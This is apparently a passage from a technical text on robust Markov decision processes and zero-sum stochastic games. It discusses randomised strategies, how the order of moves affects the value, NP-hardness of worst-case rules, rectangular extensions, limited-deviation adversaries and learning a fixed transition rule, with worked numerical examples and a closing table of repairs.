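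Fleming had already obtained the limit of such simultaneous-move games in 1964, before the theory of viscosity solutions existed. The subject then received little attention until *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) established a value in mixed strategies for games without noise. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix extended this to stochastic games two years later. They divide time into intervals, and each player makes an independent random draw for each interval. The players learn each other's draws only when the interval ends. As the longest interval shrinks, the lower and upper values converge to the same function, which is the only viscosity solution of the Isaacs equation with the averaged Hamiltonian.

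*Limit value of dynamic zero-sum games with vanishing stage duration* proves that the discrete values also converge when the players control a Markov process that runs in continuous time and both know its state. The open-and-closed guessing game shows what the limit looks like. Let matching on 1 earn 3 per unit of time. Matching on 2 earns 7 and closes the game at rate 1, which means with probability of about $\delta$ in a short time $\delta$. A closed game earns nothing and reopens at rate 1, and rewards at time $t$ count with weight $e^{-t}$. In the limit, the values satisfy

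$$v_o=\operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&7+v_c-v_o\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_c=v_o-v_c.$$

The solution is $v_o=2$ and $v_c=1$, and both players pick 1 with probability 2/3. The open state would be worth 0 if the adversary could always see the controller's number first, and 3 if the controller could always see the adversary's first.

### How often to draw

Sîrbu (2013), in *On martingale problems with continuous-time mixing and values of zero-sum games*, avoids the grid by letting the players randomise continuously. Under a strategy, a player chooses a distribution over actions based on the past path of the state, and keeps it until a stopping rule triggers a new choice. Until then, the player draws a new action from it at every instant, independently of all earlier draws. Sîrbu defines the random path of the state directly from the average drift and the average of $\sigma^2$, without modelling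 the individual draws. For example, if the actions make $\sigma$ equal to 0 or 2 with equal probability, the state behaves as if $\sigma$ were $\sqrt2$.

The proof treats each distribution as a single action in a new game. This game satisfies the Isaacs condition, so it has a value by earlier results for deterministic strategies. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there is also a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

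Sîrbu warns that the result depends on how quickly each player can act. If the adversary can change its action much faster than the controller can make new draws, it learns the result of each draw almost immediately and replies as if the controller had not randomised. In the drift example, suppose the controller draws a new $u$ every $\delta$ units of time and the adversary sees it after a delay of $\varepsilon<\delta$. The adversary plays $v=0$ until it sees $u$, then copies it. The expected drift is 1 during the delay and 0 afterwards, so the controller secures only

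$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

A controller that draws every 0.01 units of time against an adversary with a delay of 0.002 secures a value of 0.2. Dividing both times by 1,000 leaves that value unchanged, but drawing every 0.002 units against the original delay restores the full value of 1.

Fleming and Hernández–Hernández use two grids to turn the continuous solution into usable strategies. The players choose their distributions at the times of a coarse grid and draw actions from them on a much finer one. The many draws within each coarse interval nearly average out, so the state stays close to the solution of the averaged equation.

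## Changing the model when the order matters

When a check fails, the lower committed, upper committed and step-by-step values may all differ. In the three-state example with two transition rules and $\gamma=0.9$, the controller's guarantee was 2.37 against a dynamic adversary and 4.29 against a static one. Each number is correct for its type of adversary, so it makes sense to determine which type the controller faces before changing the model.

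### Which timing fits the situation

For the delivery drone, a static adversary was the right model for a dented blade, and a dynamic one was right for wind. If the environment contains people who react to the controller, Wang and colleagues recommend an adversary that can use the whole history.

One example is a program that learns to bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid and is then used in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. In the new auctions, rival bidders may adjust to the program's past bids. Modelling how they learn may be too complicated, but an adversary that uses the history can represent them.

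If the timing remains unclear, we can calculate bounds on the value. The value against a stronger adversary is a lower bound. For an upper bound, we fix any one rule the adversary is allowed to use and solve the controller's one-person problem, since no strategy can guarantee more than the best total under that rule. In the three-state example, the bounds are 2.37 and 4.74. The controller should therefore play if the outside offer is 2 and take the offer if it is 5. The exact value matters only for offers between the bounds.

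### Why the unmodified problem may be infeasible

Computing the value against a static adversary can be hard when its choices at different states are linked, because even finding the worst rule for one given strategy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows this with the graph problem mentioned earlier, in which play moves along the edges of a graph with $n$ points. The controller earns 1 at the starting point, so the adversary wants play to return there as rarely as possible.

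Let $\tau$ be the number of rounds until the first return. Every return restarts the same situation, so the controller's expected total is

$$\frac{1}{1-\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]}.$$

The argument then has three steps.

1. Since the probabilities into each point add up to 1, play spends equal shares of its time at all the points it keeps visiting. There are at most $n$ of these, so $\mathbb E[\tau]\le n$.
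2. The function $\gamma^x$ is convex, so $\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^{\mathbb E[\tau]}\ge\gamma^n$. The total is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this bound only if every return takes exactly $n$ rounds.
3. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, every allowed rule is an average of allowed deterministic rules, each of which sends different points to different points. If one of these had a loop through the start with fewer than $n$ points, play would follow that loop with positive probability and return too soon. Equality therefore requires a closed route that visits every point once. Conversely, if such a route exists, the adversary can follow it.

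A fast method for deciding whether the worst total is at most $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ would therefore also quickly decide whether a graph has such a route, called a Hamiltonian cycle. With four points and $\gamma=0.9$, a Hamiltonian cycle gives a total of 2.91. If the only edges join point 1 with point 2 and point 3 with point 4, play returns to its starting point every second round and the total is 5.26.

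The set of rules in this problem is convex, so convexity alone does not make the calculation easy. Having only a few simple unknowns may not help either. Grand-Clément proves that the problem remains NP-hard when the adversary picks a single distribution and uses it in every state. In the proof, each round draws a point of a graph from this distribution, and the controller earns 1 unless an edge joins the last two points drawn. The adversary does best by spreading the probability equally over the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. If this group has $\omega$ points, the controller earns the reward with probability $1/\omega$. Computing the worst case therefore gives $\omega$, which is NP-hard to find.

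Methods can still work well on particular problems despite these results. The method in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) builds up a list of bad transition rules. It solves the one-person problem for each rule and scores each action by the lowest of its optimal values across the list. The candidate strategy picks the action with the highest score. The method then searches for the transition rule that is worst for this strategy, adds it to the list and repeats. A version that uses neural networks was competitive with leading robust learning algorithms on standard benchmarks.

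The scores never rise as the list grows, but Zouitine and colleagues note that the scores may converge to the wrong value. Zouitine and colleagues also assume that the controller's strategy is stationary and that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. In the three-state example, where the adversary's choices for the two actions are linked, the method stops making progress. With both rules on the list, each action scores 3.84, since a controller that knows the rule can recover after one mistake. But a candidate that always plays the same action earns 0 under one of the rules, which is already on the list.

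### Randomising and convex hulls

If the values differ because the players may use only deterministic actions, the simplest change is to let them randomise. This raised the guarantee from 0 to 5 in the guessing game with simultaneous moves. It works only if the opponent cannot see the result of the draw in time to react. In medicine, randomising may be illegal or unethical, as Wang and colleagues note.

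Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary chooses separately at each state from a compact convex set of dimension $d$, the controller needs to mix at most $d+1$ actions at that state. If the adversary's options at a state vary linearly with one unknown number, two actions are enough, even if a hundred are available. The best probabilities may be irrational even when all the data are rational. In one such example from Grand-Clément, the controller must play an action with probability $\sqrt3-1$.

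If the adversary's set is not convex, we can replace it with its convex hull. When the adversary chooses separately at each state, this changes neither the step-by-step equation nor the best guarantee of a stationary controller. But it may greatly lower the guarantee of a controller that can learn, as in the three-state example, where the guarantee fell from 4.29 to 2.37.

If the adversary's choices at different states are linked, taking the convex hull can change the payoff of a single stationary strategy. In the earlier example with two states and a reward for staying put, one rule always moved play to state 0 and the other to state 1. Starting from state 0 with $\gamma=0.9$, the controller gets 10 if the adversary keeps to the first rule and 9 if it keeps to the second. If the adversary may also keep to a fixed mixture of the two rules, it can hold the controller to 4.99.

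We can avoid this loss by letting the adversary draw one complete rule at random, in secret, and keep it. The controller's guarantee doesn't change, because its average payoff over several rules is never below its payoff under the worst of them. If there are finitely many rules and the controller may randomise, the two committed values are then equal by Sion's theorem, as they were in the three-state example.

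This also gives a way to calculate the guarantee. For each distribution over the rules, we treat the unknown rule as part of a hidden state and find the controller's best expected total. The guarantee is the smallest of these totals. But this requires a calculation over beliefs, which quickly becomes large as the number of states and rules grows.

### Letting the adversary choose separately

If the adversary's choices are linked, we can remove the links with the rectangular extension, which contains every rule assembled from separate choices. The step-by-step equation is then much easier to solve, and every guarantee it gives also holds for the original set. However, the guarantee may be very pessimistic. In the earlier example with a good and a bad end, extending the set lowered it from 3/8 to 1/4, or to 0 when the adversary could choose separately for each action.

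The graph problem also shows this. Suppose all four points are joined to one another and $\gamma=0.9$. The adversary must bring play back to the start, so the controller gets at least 2.91. In the extension, the probabilities into each point no longer have to add up to 1, so the adversary can leave the start and move back and forth between two other points forever. The controller then gets only its first reward of 1.

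For some sets, though, the extension has no drawback. Suppose a few unknown factors, such as the weather and the price of fuel, determine all the transition probabilities. Each factor has its own distribution over next states, which the adversary picks from a compact set. The distribution for each state and action is a known weighted average of these factor distributions. This links the adversary's choices across states, because the same factor may affect many of them.

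Let $V$ solve the step-by-step equation for the extension, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. If the rewards do not depend on the next state, the adversary chooses each factor to minimize the expected value of $V$ at the next state. Each factor then has a single choice that is worst at every state and for every action. Together, these choices form a rule in the original set, so the extension gives the adversary no advantage. Grand-Clément concludes that the controller has an optimal stationary deterministic strategy and can find it from the extension.

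The condition on rewards is necessary. The example with a reward for staying put has a single factor, but its reward depends on the next state, and its value falls from 4.99 to 0 in the extension. If the controller instead earned 1 for each round spent in state 0, the adversary would always move play to state 1, and the controller would get 1 with or without the extension.

More generally, we can solve the equation for the extension and then look for a single rule in the original set that attains the minimum for every state and action. If there is one, the original problem has the same value as the extension.

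### Adding memory to the state

Sometimes the adversary's current options depend on its earlier choices. Working backwards with the original states then gives it too much freedom, but we may be able to fix this by adding the missing information about those choices to the state.

In a "lightning does not strike twice" model, the transition probabilities normally follow a known rule $\hat p$, and the adversary may deviate from it only a limited number of times. The controller knows how many deviations remain, and the adversary sees each action before deciding whether to deviate. Let $V_j(s)$ be the value of state $s$ with $j$ deviations left, and let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contain the distributions the adversary may use when it deviates. For $j\ge1$,

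$$V_j(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[r+\gamma V_j(s')\big],\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_p\big[r+\gamma V_{j-1}(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

With no deviations left, only the first expectation remains, so $V_0$ is the solution of an ordinary one-person problem. We can then find $V_1$ from $V_0$, $V_2$ from $V_1$, and so on. A limit of $k$ deviations requires $k+1$ copies of the states. Grand-Clément points out that the best strategy is stationary in this larger game, and that the adversary's sets don't have to be convex because the adversary chooses after seeing the action.

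The earlier choice between a gamble and a safe action, with $\gamma=0.9$, is an example. The gamble normally leads to the good state, which gives a reward of 1, but a deviation leads to the bad state, which gives 0. The safe action leads to a state that gives 0.6. From each of these states, play returns to the start, so it visits the start every two rounds.

With no deviations left, the controller always gambles and gets $V_0=0.9/0.19\approx4.74$. With one left, the value at the start satisfies

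$$V_1=\max\big\{0.54+0.81V_1,\;\min\{0.9+0.81V_1,\;0.81V_0\}\big\}.$$

The first term is the value of playing safe. The second is the value of gambling, where the adversary decides whether to save its deviation or use it. The solution is $V_1=0.81V_0\approx3.84$. The controller gambles because playing safe once and then continuing optimally would give only 3.65. The adversary uses its deviation immediately because saving it would give the controller 4.01 in expectation.

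| Deviations left | Value at the start | Controller's action | Adversary's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.74 | gamble | cannot deviate |
| 1 | 3.84 | gamble | deviates at once |
| 2 | 3.11 | gamble | deviates at once |
| 3 or more | 2.84 | play safe | has no need to deviate |

An adversary with three deviations is therefore as strong here as one with no limit. If the adversary has only one deviation, a controller that ignores the limit and always plays safe would give up about 1.00.

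The equation above applies only if the controller can tell when the adversary has deviated. Here it can, because the gamble never fails under the normal rule. If the gamble normally failed one time in ten, a visit to the bad state would not prove that the adversary had deviated, so the controller would not know how many deviations were left.

Grand-Clément also describes a more general method for games of fixed length in which play visits each state at most once. The extra label on the state is the set of transition choices the adversary can still make, given its earlier choices. A set of rules is *k-rectangular* if, for every group of remaining states, at most $k$ such labels are possible. An ordinary set with separate choices at each state needs one label, and a limit of $K$ deviations needs at most $K+1$. If the adversary must stay within one of $l$ such ordinary sets, the label must show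 which of them are still possible, which may require up to $2^l-1$ labels. The controller must also observe the transition probabilities, which most applications do not allow.

The same idea works for the three-state example because the controller can infer the static adversary's rule from one transition. We divide the start state into three states, one where the controller doesn't know the rule and one for each rule it may have learned. Once the controller knows the rule, the start state has value 4.74. Before that, the controller tosses a coin, so the value is $0.45+0.81\cdot4.74\approx4.29$. Working backwards through this larger model gives the correct guarantee.

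### Learning a fixed rule

If the controller cannot identify the rule from one transition, it may be able to estimate it. Wang and colleagues propose a strategy that explores for $n$ rounds and then stops exploring.

1. Choose actions at random until play reaches a chosen state, try a chosen action there and record the next state. Repeat this until there are $m$ observations for every state and action.
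2. Use the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
3. Solve the one-person problem with these estimates and follow its solution from then on.

Their Theorem 6 assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an adversary that keeps one rule. Under every allowed rule, the controller must also be able to get from any state to any other within an average of $D$ rounds. Let $G$ be the best guarantee of any strategy and $G_n$ the guarantee of the learning strategy with $n=1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, rounded to a whole number. The theorem says that

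$$(1-\gamma)(G-G_n)\to0\qquad\text{as }\gamma\to1.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the totals into averages, so a patient controller loses almost nothing per round by using this strategy. The proof compares this controller with one that knows the rule from the start, so it also shows that the difference between the upper and lower committed values disappears when we rescale them to averages. Wang and colleagues state the theorem for adversaries that choose separately at each state, but the proof considers one rule at a time, so it also covers choices linked across states.

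The bound on the average loss shrinks slowly, like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ apart from logarithmic factors, so making it ten times smaller requires making $1-\gamma$ ten thousand times smaller. The formula for the number of observations is very cautious. In the three-state example, with both actions available in every state, it gives $m=n/1536$, rounded down. The controller therefore gets even one observation of each kind only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.9999996, although a single transition would reveal the rule. Wang and colleagues remark that a better balance between exploring and using the results would improve the rate.

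The condition on $D$ excludes games in which an experiment can do permanent damage, such as the earlier choice between two doors. Random exploration may also take a very long time, because the bound on the time needed grows like the number of actions to the power $D$. A controller that is not allowed to randomise needs a known deterministic rule that keeps visiting every state, whatever the adversary has chosen.

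Learning can help even when the adversary's set is convex. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the adversary fixes a single probability $p$ of moving to state 0, which applies in every state and for every action. The controller bets on whether the state will change. The reward is 0 for a correct bet on "same", 1 for a correct bet on "change", and $-1$ for a wrong bet.

The best stationary strategy bets on "same" with probability 2/3 and loses an average of 1/3 per round. Grand-Clément improves on this by treating the state in round 1 as a clue to whether $p$ is above or below ½. From round 2 onwards, this strategy loses at most 1/4 per round on average. Every transition gives information about $p$, so the controller can keep refining its estimate without running experiments. Once it knows $p$ almost exactly, it loses at most about 1/9 per round, with the worst cases at $p=\tfrac13$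 and $p=\tfrac23$.

A controller that learns also has to consider what happens if the adversary is not static after all. In the three-state example, the original learning strategy guaranteed only 0.45 against a dynamic adversary. The controller can protect itself by tossing coins forever as soon as the learned action fails. It still gets 4.29 against a static adversary, and its guarantee against a dynamic one rises to

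$$0.45+0.81\cdot(0.81\cdot2.37)\approx2.00.$$

This is close to the 2.37 that it could secure by tossing coins from the start. The safeguard works because a single failure proves that the rule has changed. With random transitions, the controller would need a statistical test, which might react too late or raise a false alarm.

### Repairs for each failed condition

The following table also includes repairs from earlier sections.

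| What fails | Possible repair | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The order within a step matters for deterministic actions | Let the players randomise | The opponent must not see the draw in time to react |
| The adversary's options at a state are not convex | Use the convex hull at that state | May remove the benefit of learning a fixed rule |
| The adversary keeps one of finitely many rules, and the committed values differ | Let it draw the rule in secret | The guarantee stays the same, but finding it requires beliefs about the rule |
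| The adversary's choices at different states or actions are linked | Use the rectangular extension, and check whether one original rule is worst everywhere | Very pessimistic if no such rule exists |
| The adversary can deviate only a few times | Add the number of deviations left to the state | The controller must be able to recognise deviations |
| The adversary keeps an unknown rule | Learn the rule | Needs patience, reversible mistakes and a rule that stays fixed |
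| A stationary controller cannot reach the step-by-step value | Add the round number or other memory to the state | More states, and the controller needs a clock or memory |
| The players share the same information but cannot see the state | Use their shared belief as the state | There may be infinitely many beliefs |
| The players have different information | Choose an action for each possible observation, or use prescriptions | Larger calculations, and possibly only bounds on the value |
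| The payoff jumps, and the values differ even with randomising | Find out who really moves second, or change the rule for ties | Changing the rule for ties changes the game |
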